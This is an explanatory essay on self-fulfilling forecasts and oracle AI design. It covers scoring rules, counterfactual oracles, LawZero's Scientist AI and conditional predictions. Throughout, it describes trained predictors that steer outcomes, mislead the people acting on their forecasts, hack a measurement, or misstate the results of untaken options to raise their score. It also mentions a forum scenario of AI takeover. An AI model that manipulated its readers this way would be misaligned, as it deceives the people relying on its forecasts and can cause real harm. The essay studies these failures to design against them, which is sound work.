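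To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes and calculated the best report under the quadratic score. The calculation finished in time for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. Half of the distances were between 0.042 and 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast could influence outcomes more and when the self-consistent forecast was far from an even split.

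They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 per cent are common in this toy setting. This result depends on the random functions they chose, which they did not fit to any real crowd. The simulations also involve no trained AI. They show what a perfect maximiser of the score would announce, but do not test whether training produces one.

### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced terms for two properties that a trained predictor might have. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the outcomes it would itself bring about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error when all are tested on the outcomes that this model brings about.

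Their example is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads rises with the model's forecast. Suppose red coins land heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance of heads by one point.

| Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores its own influence) | 72% | 0.2020 |
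| 72.2% (stable) | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75% (optimal) | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal forecast is 2.5 points too high, yet it has the lowest average error because it makes the coin slightly less random. The stable forecast is exactly right, as it always is under a strictly proper score. If the outcomes stay fixed at g(p), the best report is g(p), so p can be stable only if p = g(p). "Performatively stable" then means the same as "self-consistent".

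The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues describes the optimal point as typically more desirable, since it has the lowest error, but harder to find and verify. A forecaster can check that a forecast is stable by announcing it and comparing it with the outcomes, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what would have followed every other forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose standard of honesty is self-consistency, prefer the stable point. A company that minimises prediction error therefore has reason to want a different model from a dispatcher who relies on the forecast. The choice matters little if people react weakly to the forecast, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are then close together for well-behaved measures of error. In the bank example, however, they can be 90 points apart.

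### Retraining and steering

Companies usually retrain their models when outcomes change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes retraining as the main response when a model's own predictions change the data. Suppose the newspaper's AI announces that a bank run is certain, and that the data come from many similar banks.

1. Runs follow at 94.6 per cent of the banks.
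2. The training program takes these outcomes as given and looks for the forecast that would have scored best on them. Under a strictly proper score, that is 94.6 per cent.
3. The AI announces 94.6 per cent at the next group of banks, and 92.6 per cent of them have runs.
4. Retraining lowers the forecast to 92.6 per cent, and further rounds bring it down to 90.

Retraining has removed the exaggeration. At 90 per cent the outcomes match the forecast, so the program has nothing left to correct. Retraining does not account for how a different forecast would have changed the outcomes. If the process converges, it therefore converges to a stable prediction. As with the newspaper's weekly corrections, the starting point, not the score, determines which stable prediction it reaches.

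A second kind of training program tries different announcements and reinforces those that score well. Suppose the AI usually announces 90 per cent but sometimes 91. At the banks where it announces 91 per cent, the chance of a run is 90.6 per cent and the average score is 0.830, compared with 0.820 at the others. The program reinforces the higher announcement. An announcement of 92 then scores better still, and the process continues to 100 per cent. The program doesn't need a model of depositors or any information that forecasts affect banks, because the scores it compares already include the effect of each announcement.

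The two programs can use the same scoring rule and the same banks. The first program uses only the first term of the expression for how the score changes, 4(g(p) − p) + (4p − 2)s, while the second uses both. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference in terms of a "stop-gradient", an instruction that makes a program treat a quantity as constant when it calculates which way to adjust. Applying it to the outcome leaves only the first term, which pushes the prediction towards accuracy.

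They found a similar result for prediction markets, where the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast. No trader can shift the price far enough to gain much by changing the outcome, so each does best by betting on what he expects to happen.

A predictor can do harm even if it doesn't steer toward predictable outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction. The death then enters the records as a correct prediction, and retraining on those records would strengthen the pattern. No part of this process searches for predictable outcomes. Stable predictions are accurate, and the score gives the predictor no reason to choose one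 over another, but these properties don't guarantee safety.

### What the training data leave open

Many forecasting AIs learn from questions that were settled before training began. Their answers can't affect the outcomes, so the data contain no examples in which steering the outcome would have improved the score. Hudson and Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data don't determine what the AI will do later, when people read its answers, because several policies would have earned the same score in training.

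The bank shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the chance of a run is 50 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast.

| What the AI has learned to do | It announces | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens when nobody reads the forecast | 50% | 47.6% |
| Start there and correct the forecast until it matches the outcome | 10% | 10% |
| Announce whatever it expects to score best | 100% | 94.6% |

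All three policies give the same answers on old questions, because the forecasts don't change the outcomes. Neither more data of the same kind nor a test on held-out old questions would distinguish them.

Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect training to produce an honest policy. An AI that maximises its expected score must estimate the probabilities and then work out which report will score best. An AI that simply reports its estimates skips the second step. Under a proper scoring rule, that step never improved the score during training, so if training favours simpler policies, it should favour honest reporting.

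The two policies also differ when several answers are self-consistent. In their example, reporting either an 80 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of one outcome would make the reported figure true. A score-maximiser reports 80 per cent because it scores 0.68 under the quadratic score, against 0.58 for 30 per cent. An honest reporter has no preference between them and needs another way to choose.

The simplicity argument is plausible but hard to rely on. Engineers can't easily measure which policy is simpler to describe in a large neural network. A capable AI may also have learned to plan for other tasks, in which case searching for the best-scoring report might require little extra machinery. And an AI that reports its estimates honestly may or may not take the announcement into account when forming them, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

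Old data also don't determine how far ahead the AI looks. An AI is *myopic* if it treats each forecast separately. A non-myopic AI might give a worse forecast today to get easier questions later. For example, it might announce a bank run because a failed bank is easy to forecast every week afterwards. Hudson and Treutlein note that an AI that maximises its total accuracy over time would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas one that minimises its total inaccuracy would benefit from having no more questions at all.

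One commenter thought that AIs that only answer questions would obviously be myopic by default. The reply was that this is more likely than not, but nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways steering could arise even if nobody trains an AI through the effects of its forecasts. An AI might search among possible predictions and compare their expected scores. It might learn from historical data and then generalise badly when it can influence outcomes. Developers might build powerful models by some method other than the usual step-by-step adjustment. Steering might also arise through selection. If ten newspapers use different AIs and all switch to the one with the best record, they will tend to choose an AI whose announcements made events predictable, even if each AI was trained only on old questions.

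### Evidence from trained forecasters

Developers now use these same scores to train language models to forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes agents that forecast the same event on several dates and receive a negative Brier score as their main reward, so smaller errors bring a higher reward. The agents try different answers, and training reinforces the better ones. The questions have already been resolved, so the answers can't affect the outcomes, and the agents can increase this reward only by being more accurate. If their answers did affect the events, the same training would teach the agents to steer them.

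Even in this simple case, models that share an incentive for honesty can behave differently. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained language models on resolved events using five proper scoring rules, all of which in theory reward the honest probability. The resulting models had fairly similar overall accuracy but differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. The best report under a rule is therefore an imperfect guide to what a model trained on that rule will announce.

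Extreme forecasts alone are not evidence of steering either. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for too long may drift towards forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent. The outcomes in such training are fixed, so the drift can't be an attempt to influence them, and the paper treats it as a sign of poor search and reasoning. To detect steering, researchers would have to compare the forecasts a model announces when people will react to them with those it announces when people won't.

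A model trained on open questions could affect the outcomes it is rewarded for predicting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model gathers evidence on unresolved questions and receives its reward after they resolve. If people read the forecasts and acted on them before then, the reward would depend partly on their reactions. Forecasts that nobody outside the project sees have no such effect, even if the outcome is still uncertain when the model makes them.

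People sometimes move towards an AI's predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose in each of five rounds between taking one box and taking two, and afterwards learned what the AI had predicted. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the rounds because participants changed their choices, mostly when the AI kept predicting that they would take two boxes. The AI didn't learn during the study, so the experiment isn't evidence that training teaches an AI to steer people. But a developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would think the AI was getting better at predicting, and a program that selected predictors by accuracy would reward influence over people's choices along with any skill at predicting them.

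The direct evidence that trained predictors learn to steer their readers comes from toy settings. In an environment Hudson built, models learned to improve their scores by misleading the person who acted on their predictions. Further training without the incentive reduced the behaviour, but more slowly and less completely than a scoring method that makes models compete with one another. These models were far simpler than a language model, and Hudson designed the environment to reward manipulation. The results show that ordinary training can produce this strategy when it raises the score, but they don't measure how often misleading people would raise the score of a forecaster whose readers are real depositors or drivers.

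## Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction

An AI can raise its score by influencing its readers only if the score depends on what happens after they read its answers. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of the perverse donor, designed an oracle AI that is scored only when nobody reads its answers. He calls it a counterfactual oracle. It makes *counterfactual predictions*, which describe what would happen if nobody read them.

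A newspaper that used one to forecast bank runs would follow these steps:

1. The AI writes down the probability of a run, and nobody looks at it yet.
2. A random device that the AI can't influence erases the answer with a probability of, say, one in ten.
3. After an erasure, the newspaper prints no forecast. A program keeps a copy that no person sees, and scores it once everyone knows whether there was a run.
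4. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the newspaper prints it and the AI gets no score.

Let b be the baseline and e the probability of erasure. Under the quadratic score, the expected score for writing p is

e(b² + (1 − b)² − 2(p − b)²).

The depositors' reaction, g(p), doesn't appear in this formula because the AI is scored only when they haven't read the prediction. The AI can improve its score only by moving p closer to b. In the earlier bank example, where the baseline is 50 per cent, the counterfactual oracle would predict a 50 per cent chance of a run. An AI scored on every answer would announce that a run is certain, and so cause one about 19 times in 20.

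### Four designs in a toy example

Armstrong compared this design with three others in a simulation. On each turn, an oracle announces a number between −5 and 5 and then observes an outcome. It tries to minimise the squared difference between the two. The announcement affects both the average outcome and how widely outcomes scatter around it. The table gives some values from his formulas.

| Announcement | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected squared error |
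|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The announcements −2 and 4 are self-consistent because the average outcome after each one matches it. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the oracle can get an error of zero by hacking the measurement or tricking a person.

The *deluded* oracle takes no account of its own influence. It starts with a random number and then always announces the average of the outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. It settled at 4 in 69.3 per cent of the runs and got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed, in the rest. Outcomes tend to move away from −2, and 70 per cent of the possible starting points lie above it. By then its squared error was 16 or 9, worse than in its early turns, when it was still learning.

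The *low-bandwidth* oracle learns from the effects of its announcements but can use only the 11 whole numbers. It spends 1,000 turns trying them all, then repeats the one with the lowest average error. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of the runs and −3 in the rest. The two have the same expected error, although −2 is right on average and −3 is always off by exactly 1.

The *high-bandwidth* oracle uses the same method with 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. It finds that −2.5 beats every whole number, but it also finds the cheat at 2.5 and announces 2.5 for the rest of the run. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided this only because Armstrong hadn't put the cheat at a whole number. Restricting an AI's answers makes it less likely to find a harmful one, but doesn't remove its incentive to use one it finds.

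On every turn, the *counterfactual* oracle's prediction has a one-in-ten chance of being erased before anyone reads it. After an erasure, events unfold as if the oracle had announced 0, so the average outcome is 1. The oracle averages past outcomes as the deluded one does, but it uses only the turns with erasures, so its estimate soon settles at 1. Writing 2.5 would gain it nothing, because the cheat works only if someone reads the number.

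On the other nine turns in ten, people do receive the "1", and the average outcome is then 2. On those turns, the "1" is an estimate of what would have happened after an erasure, and Armstrong is clear that it isn't a forecast of what follows. If treated as one, it has an expected squared error of 2, twice that of the low-bandwidth oracle's choices.

His design also assumes that the oracle minimises its error on each turn separately. An oracle that minimised its total error over many turns might choose a printed answer that makes a later erased question easier to answer.

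### Whether the reader can use the answer

Suppose a researcher asks a counterfactual oracle whether the woman with the newspaper will think about elephants. It writes "2 per cent", which is right if the device erases the answer. If someone reads the answer to her, it still correctly describes what would have happened if nobody had read it, but it no longer predicts what she will do.

Heitzig thinks this makes the counterfactual question the wrong one to ask. The question assumes that the person asking never learns the answer, but she knows when she asks that she will read it. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one she is in.

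The objection holds for the woman with the newspaper and for depositors deciding whether to withdraw their savings. It is weaker when the reader isn't one of the people whose reactions affect the outcome. On the busy Friday, the baseline is a 90 per cent chance of a jam. If the ambulance dispatcher sees that figure but drivers don't, she can plan her routes around it, since one dispatcher hardly affects the traffic. The figure misleads her only if the radio station broadcasts it too.

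A baseline also helps someone decide whether to act. An engineer who may open an extra lane needs to know how bad traffic would be if she didn't, and a newspaper editor may want to know how likely a run on a bank is before deciding whether to print anything about it. Both can use the baseline as a point of comparison without believing that its premise will stay true.

Heitzig's own method also depends on this comparison. His set-valued answers always include the baseline, so an AI using his method must estimate what would happen without an answer before it gives one. Occasionally erasing an answer would provide data for that estimate.

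### Questions that leave nothing to score

A counterfactual oracle can learn only from outcomes that people observe after an erasure. If it forecasts jams on the bridge once a day, with a one-in-ten chance of erasure, it gets about 36 scored answers a year. If the baseline is 80 per cent and every day is alike, chance alone will typically move the share of those days with jams about seven points away from 80 per cent. A forecast of a presidential election probably won't be erased, in which case it can't be scored.

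Erasures also deprive readers of forecasts they asked for, and people could die if a flood forecast is erased. Making erasures rarer reduces this harm but leaves even less to learn from.

Some answers have no outcome to check unless someone reads them. If a doctor asks which drug to try and the device erases the answer, no patient takes the drug because the AI recommended it. The AI can still estimate how patients would fare without advice, but their results wouldn't show whether the advice was good.

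An easier approach is to train an AI only on predictions that nobody read before the events happened. One participant in a forum discussion described this as the core of the counterfactual design, since the AI's output then can't influence the outcomes that train it. Another replied that a superintelligent AI could work out that self-fulfilling predictions exist. In his scenario, an AI asked to complete a text considers the hypothesis that a hostile AI has already taken over and filled the solar system with completions that would corrupt the AI predicting them. Because these completions would outnumber all others, the predicting AI outputs one, becomes corrupted and carries out the takeover. The first participant found this far-fetched, and it does require a long chain of odd steps.

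A more ordinary worry about the approach that takes fewer resources is that an AI may respond differently to questions whose answers people will read than to those it saw in training. Hudson and Treutlein raised this worry about old questions. Random erasure guards against it better, because the AI writes its answer before the device makes its draw, so it can't tell whether the answer will be scored or shown to readers.

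### Several oracles at once

Erasing one AI's answer doesn't help much if people read another AI's answer to the same question. Suppose two newspapers use counterfactual oracles to forecast the same bank run, and each erases one answer in a hundred, independently of the other. When the first newspaper prints nothing, depositors almost always see the second newspaper's figure and react to it.

Each oracle therefore does best by predicting the outcome that the other's forecast would produce. With the earlier reaction function and a baseline of 50 per cent, they can settle at about 11 per cent each or about 89 per cent each, and neither can then improve its score by changing its answer alone. Each oracle meets Armstrong's conditions individually, but together they end up close to the self-consistent answers of 10 and 90 per cent.

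The newspapers could fix this by using the same random draw, so that both answers are withheld at the same time. This is easy for two cooperating newspapers but much harder for competing companies with millions of users.

### Predictors with no model of themselves

John Maxwell argued that a predictor trained on data would not by default identify itself in its model of the world. He later described three ways such a predictor could make self-fulfilling predictions without recognising its own influence.

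A machine's reputation can lead to a self-consistent forecast. Suppose machine A's data include machine B's excellent record and a regulator's plan to consult B before deciding whether to close a bank. A predicts by writing a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. Given B's record, a story in which B's forecast is wrong looks implausible. A therefore changes either B's forecast or the later events until they agree, and its story then contains a self-consistent forecast. A could do the same even if its only information about itself was that "there is a machine whose predictions always come true".

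Maxwell wasn't sure that this would happen, since a change that fixes one part of the story may spoil another. But a story with a self-consistent forecast is among the most plausible, so a thorough search would tend to find one. For example, a program might keep a million versions of the story, each with a different forecast from B, and drop those in which B turns out to be wrong.

Faulty simulation can also lead a machine towards a forecast that stays true once announced. A machine that simulates itself in detail must also simulate its simulation, and so on until it runs out of computing power. Suppose the innermost copy crashes without giving an answer. On the busy Friday, the copy above it predicts what happens without a forecast, a 90 per cent chance of a jam. Each copy above that predicts what would happen if the prediction from the copy below were announced. These predictions follow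 the step-by-step corrections described earlier, so with enough layers they approach 56.25 per cent. The same can happen when the outermost machine simulates a different machine that simulates itself.

Repeated use can have the same effect without any simulation. If operators keep asking about Friday's traffic, and each time the machine receives the last forecast it gave drivers, its answers go through the same sequence. Two machines that receive each other's forecasts could also produce this sequence together.

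Maxwell suggested telling the machine to assume that people will ignore its answer, and perhaps also the answers of every other highly accurate predictor, existing or future. This would remove the feedback if the machine followed the instruction. But the more people rely on such predictors, the less the imagined world resembles the real one, and the less recent data there is about it.

### The Scientist AI

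LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to remove the incentive to influence readers without erasing answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a non-technical overview of LawZero's plan in March. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a more formal version in July. In that version, a neural network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and separate code called the Scaffold determines what to tell people.

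The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data that separates established facts from things people have said. "Newton has an apple" and "Newton said in 1666 that he had an apple" are different records, so the Predictor can learn from the second without assuming the first is true. It is trained to match the probabilities that follow from the data and a set of starting assumptions by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

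Training must not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of its answers' effects, observed or predicted. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. It rules out reinforcing announcements that made a bank run easier to predict, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best record. The Predictor may still learn about the effects of forecasts. If the newspaper announces 90 per cent and a bank run follows, developers can include both events in the data for later training.

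### Treating an answer as an intervention

The Predictor must also estimate the probability of a run if the system announces a given figure q. It has to treat the announcement as an *intervention*, as if somebody outside the system had set the figure. Otherwise it might reason that it would announce 90 per cent only if the bank's accounts looked bad, and so take the announcement as evidence about the accounts. Setting the figure from outside can change what depositors do next, but it has no effect on what is already in the accounts.

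The answer to this question is the Predictor's estimate of g(q). The Scaffold can compare the estimates for different values of q and look for a value where g(q) = q. If there are several, it chooses among them by an audited rule of the kind described earlier. If there are none, it can announce a value of q that makes the difference between q and g(q) about as small as possible.

There may be no forecast with a small mismatch. In the example of the highway authority's extra lane, the smallest mismatch is 30 points, when a forecast of exactly 50 per cent leads to a 20 per cent chance of a jam. For Bob, it is 50 points. A reader who believed either forecast would be badly misled, so it would be better to give no answer, or to state the mismatch with the forecast.

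The Scaffold uses a counterfactual prediction to decide when to withhold an answer. Suppose the harm to avoid is a bank run, which has a 50 per cent probability if the system gives no prediction. Announcing a 90 per cent probability would raise the odds of a run from 1:1 to 9:1, while announcing 10 per cent would lower them to 1:9. The Scaffold withholds an answer that would raise the odds by more than a set amount, so it could block the 90 per cent forecast and release the 10 per cent one. Bengio and colleagues note that this comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option. That assumption would fail if depositors took a missing forecast as a bad sign.

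### How the counterfactual question changed

Heitzig credits a 2024 paper by Bengio and others, and the March overview, with suggesting that people ask an oracle only counterfactual questions. He objects to what he takes to be the simplest version, which is to ask what would happen if the answer were deleted or had no effect.

In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues would instead have the AI suppose that it gives the answer q, even though it may really give a different one, and estimate the probability of the event in that case. They would repeat this for many values of q. For whichever value the AI then announces, the premise is true, so the objection about a false premise doesn't apply.

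The July paper still frames this question in terms of interventions, and adds "no prediction" as one of the possible settings. This also covers the case where the answer is deleted, but the paper uses that case to judge the risk of announcing a prediction rather than as the forecast people receive.

The two papers also differ on how to choose among self-consistent answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest ignoring consequences when choosing, for example by picking the least definite answer about the future. If that means the figure closest to 50 per cent, the AI in the bank example would announce 60 per cent. The July paper allows the Scaffold to prefer the answer with less predicted harm, which is 10 per cent. A run is then one-sixth as likely, but somebody has to define harm.

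### What LawZero has proved and what it has built

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance precisely. Roughly, if the starting assumptions treat two futures as interchangeable, swapping their labels may change the Predictor's answers only by swapping the labels in those answers too. They prove that the ideal probabilities, which training aims at, meet this condition.

They illustrate it with a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If the AI announces a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the counter will move right, that becomes the true probability. The AI could therefore steer the counter towards 10 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and every announcement would be accurate.

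Consequence-invariance rules out steering towards 10. Swapping left and right turns position 5 into position −5, so an AI that announces 75 per cent at 5 must announce 25 per cent at −5. To steer towards 10, it would have to announce 75 per cent at both. The condition rules out many hidden goals, but not all of them. An AI could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than the designers accept, even after the Scaffold has withheld the riskiest answers. Among Predictors equally far from the ideal probabilities, a certain share may be dangerous before training. The bound is the largest such share at any distance, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If the share were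 one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they should be, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards that coordination. Their argument is plausible for a long campaign of deception but weaker for a bank run, which a single forecast might cause. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. The theorem also covers only one Predictor, and they leave open whether its protection holds when several interact, as the two newspapers' oracles do.

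LawZero has built much less than it has specified. The March overview describes the work as under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. The July paper sets out what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it. Testers who see only a Predictor's answers also can't easily tell whether its training followed the paper's rule of consequence invariance. Neither paper reports tests of a complete Scientist AI.

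A working version would also need reliable estimates of g(q) for figures that nobody has announced. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. That could teach a Predictor how announcements work in general, but it would not show how a particular bank's depositors would react to a forecast of 90 per cent if the newspaper had only ever printed 10 per cent.

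## Predicting the result of each possible response

Even when a forecaster doesn't know how people will react to her forecast, she can sometimes predict what will follow from each possible response. If a traveller hears "you will miss the train", he may hurry and catch it, making the prediction false. The prediction "if you leave by six you will catch the train, and if you leave later you will miss it" can stay true whatever he decides. A *conditional prediction* is a set of such if-then statements, one for each possible response.

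This works if the announcement affects the outcome only by changing what people do. The forecast may change when the traveller sets out, but it doesn't delay the train. Once his departure time is fixed, the forecast no longer affects whether he catches the train.

### An epidemic that no single forecast gets right

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij give the example of health officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 per cent. Distancing always leads to few cases, and without it there are always many. A forecast above 50 per cent therefore brings the chance down to 0, while any other forecast leaves it at 100 per cent, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

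Suppose the forecaster instead predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. The officials choose distancing, and few cases follow, as she predicted. Her other prediction would also have come true if they had chosen differently.

The example still works if the results are less certain. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, uses an 80 per cent chance of many cases without distancing and a 25 per cent chance with it. No single figure is a correct forecast, but the pair is, even if the officials toss a coin or do the opposite of what the figures suggest.

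A conditional prediction would therefore stay true once announced even if Bob, the rebel with the button, were in charge of public health, but it wouldn't predict what Bob would do. It helps most when its reader chooses the response. On the busy Friday, a forecaster could truthfully tell the ambulance dispatcher how likely a jam is if few drivers change route and how likely it is if many do. But to plan her routes, the dispatcher would still need to know how many drivers will change theirs.

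Climate scientists already make predictions in this form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, publishes projections of global temperature for several scenarios of future emissions. Governments may cut emissions in response to these projections. Such cuts could falsify a plain forecast of the temperature, but they don't falsify the projection for high emissions, because they only make a different scenario the relevant one.

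### When a correct conditional prediction must exist

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove a theorem about when this method is safe for a forecaster who knows which things can affect which, but not how or how strongly. She can be certain that a correct conditional prediction exists if and only if the announcement cannot affect the outcome except through the responses she has listed.

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, makes this more exact. In the safe case the graph is

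F → A → Y,

where F is the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. It follows that

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Here do(F) means that the forecast is an intervention, as in LawZero's design. The equation means that once the response is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome, so P(Y | A) is the one correct conditional prediction. Statisticians say that A "d-separates" F from Y, meaning that A blocks every path in the graph that could link the forecast to the outcome.

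The guarantee fails if there is also a side route, F → V → Y, that doesn't pass through A. To prove this, Boeken and his co-authors in effect put a contrarian on that route. In the epidemic, V might be citizens who, whatever the officials order, stay at home if the forecast lists many cases for at least one response, and otherwise go out and infect one another. If the forecaster lists "many cases" for either response, there will be few under both, and if she lists "few cases" for both, there will be many. No pair of predictions is right for both responses, and the graph alone can't rule out citizens like these.

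Real citizens are less perverse, so a correct conditional prediction may exist even with a side route. For example, the fixed-point argument may supply one if their reaction is continuous. But citizens can easily make a careless prediction false. If they read "80 per cent without distancing", many will stay at home without an order, and the chance will be lower than 80 per cent. The forecaster has to include their voluntary behaviour among the responses. Boeken and his co-authors mention a simpler way to avoid the problem. Researchers forecasting Covid-19 in Germany and Poland looked only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures would have little time to change the figures.

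The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose the virus is equally likely to be a severe or a mild strain, and only the officials know which. With distancing, the chance of many cases is 40 per cent for the severe strain and 10 per cent for the mild one. If an alarming forecast makes the officials order distancing for either strain, the chance of many cases given distancing is 25 per cent. If a reassuring forecast makes them order it only for the severe strain, that chance is 40 per cent. The correct chance given distancing therefore depends on the forecast.

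### Why it doesn't help with elephants

The forecaster could tell the woman with the newspaper, "If you keep reading, you will not think about elephants." She keeps reading and thinks about elephants, because hearing the word causes the thought before she has decided what to do. Adding predictions that begin "if you do the crossword" or "if you leave the room" does not help, because the thought comes whichever she chooses.

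The forecaster could condition the prediction on whether the listener hears it: "If you hear this, the chance is 98 per cent, and if you don't, it is 2 per cent." Both statements are true, but once she hears them, only the 98 per cent applies to her. That figure is the self-consistent prediction described earlier, and the 2 per cent is the counterfactual one.

Many forecasts of events that depend on public fear or confidence have the same difficulty. Suppose a central bank asks an AI how likely a bank run is if it guarantees deposits and how likely if it doesn't. If only the central bank reads the answer, the answer may affect the outcome only through the bank's decision. But if a newspaper prints "a run is likely without a guarantee", depositors may start queuing before the central bank has decided anything. Predictions that would have been correct if only officials had read them can therefore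 be wrong once they are public.

Where the conditions hold, conditional predictions are also easier to learn from data. Retraining on data that earlier forecasts have influenced may take many rounds, as with the bank runs, and may end with a bad forecast. But if distancing leads to many cases in 25 per cent of towns whatever the forecast was, a model needs only one round of training on data from enough towns. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove this for models flexible enough to represent the truth, as long as every response has some chance of occurring after every forecast. Otherwise, the data may contain no examples of some responses.

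### A false forecast that nobody can check

An AI can sometimes score higher with an incorrect conditional prediction than with a correct one. Officials can check a forecast only for the response they choose, so an AI rewarded for accuracy can misstate the results of the other responses to steer officials towards the response whose outcome is easiest to predict.

Suppose the officials choose whichever response has the lower forecast chance of many cases, and the AI receives the quadratic score for that forecast. (The scores are an original calculation from Boeken's figures.)

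| Forecast without distancing | Forecast with distancing | Officials choose | Chance of many cases | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | distancing | 25% | 0.625 |
| 80% | 90% | no distancing | 80% | 0.680 |

The AI scores higher by claiming that distancing would make things worse, because 80 per cent is further from an even chance than 25 per cent. The officials would find nothing wrong in its record afterwards, because the 80 per cent it announced for the response they chose was correct.

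The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike removes this problem when a single predictor advises someone who always takes the action with the best forecast. Such a rule can't ensure both that the predictor does best by being honest about the best action and that the decision-maker takes it. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. An honest predictor gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69, because the decision-maker takes the better action, which is as likely to fail as to succeed. If the predictor falsely gives the better action a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, which raises the predictor's average score to −0.56 but halves the chance of success.

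In both examples, the forecast for the chosen action is accurate. Boeken describes a case where it is not, with the same two actions but a decision-maker who reacts more erratically. The correct forecasts of 50 and 25 per cent lead him to take the first action, while forecasts of 40 per cent for both lead him to take the second. The average squared error is 0.25 for the correct forecasts and 0.21 for the false ones, so the predictor scores better by announcing 40 per cent for an action that succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

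Human experts can have a further motive for steering. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts trade on the result of each possible action before somebody picks one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70 and 80. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, but cancels all bets on whoever isn't hired. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because he had no correction to make to B's forecast. If he raises A's figure to 70 and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for what he knew about A.

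### Occasional random choice

Chen and colleagues remove the motive by having the decision-maker choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. She then divides the score for the action she takes by the probability that she would choose it.

For example, the officials could choose the response with the better-looking forecast 19 times in 20 and the other response once in 20. When they choose the rarer response, they would multiply its forecast's score by 20 to offset how rarely it is chosen. In general, if a response has probability d and its forecast's ordinary score is s, they divide the score by d, so the response contributes d × (s/d) = s to the expected total, however likely it is. The AI therefore can't gain by making a response more or less likely, and it gets its best expected score by forecasting both honestly.

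Chen and colleagues also prove that no score can make honesty the only best policy in such a market unless every action has some chance of being chosen. Deliberately skipping distancing in one in 20 epidemics, chosen at random, would raise the average chance of many cases only from 25 to about 28 per cent, but officials would have to skip it whenever the draw selected that option. Some actions, such as giving a patient a drug that is probably fatal, should never be given any chance.

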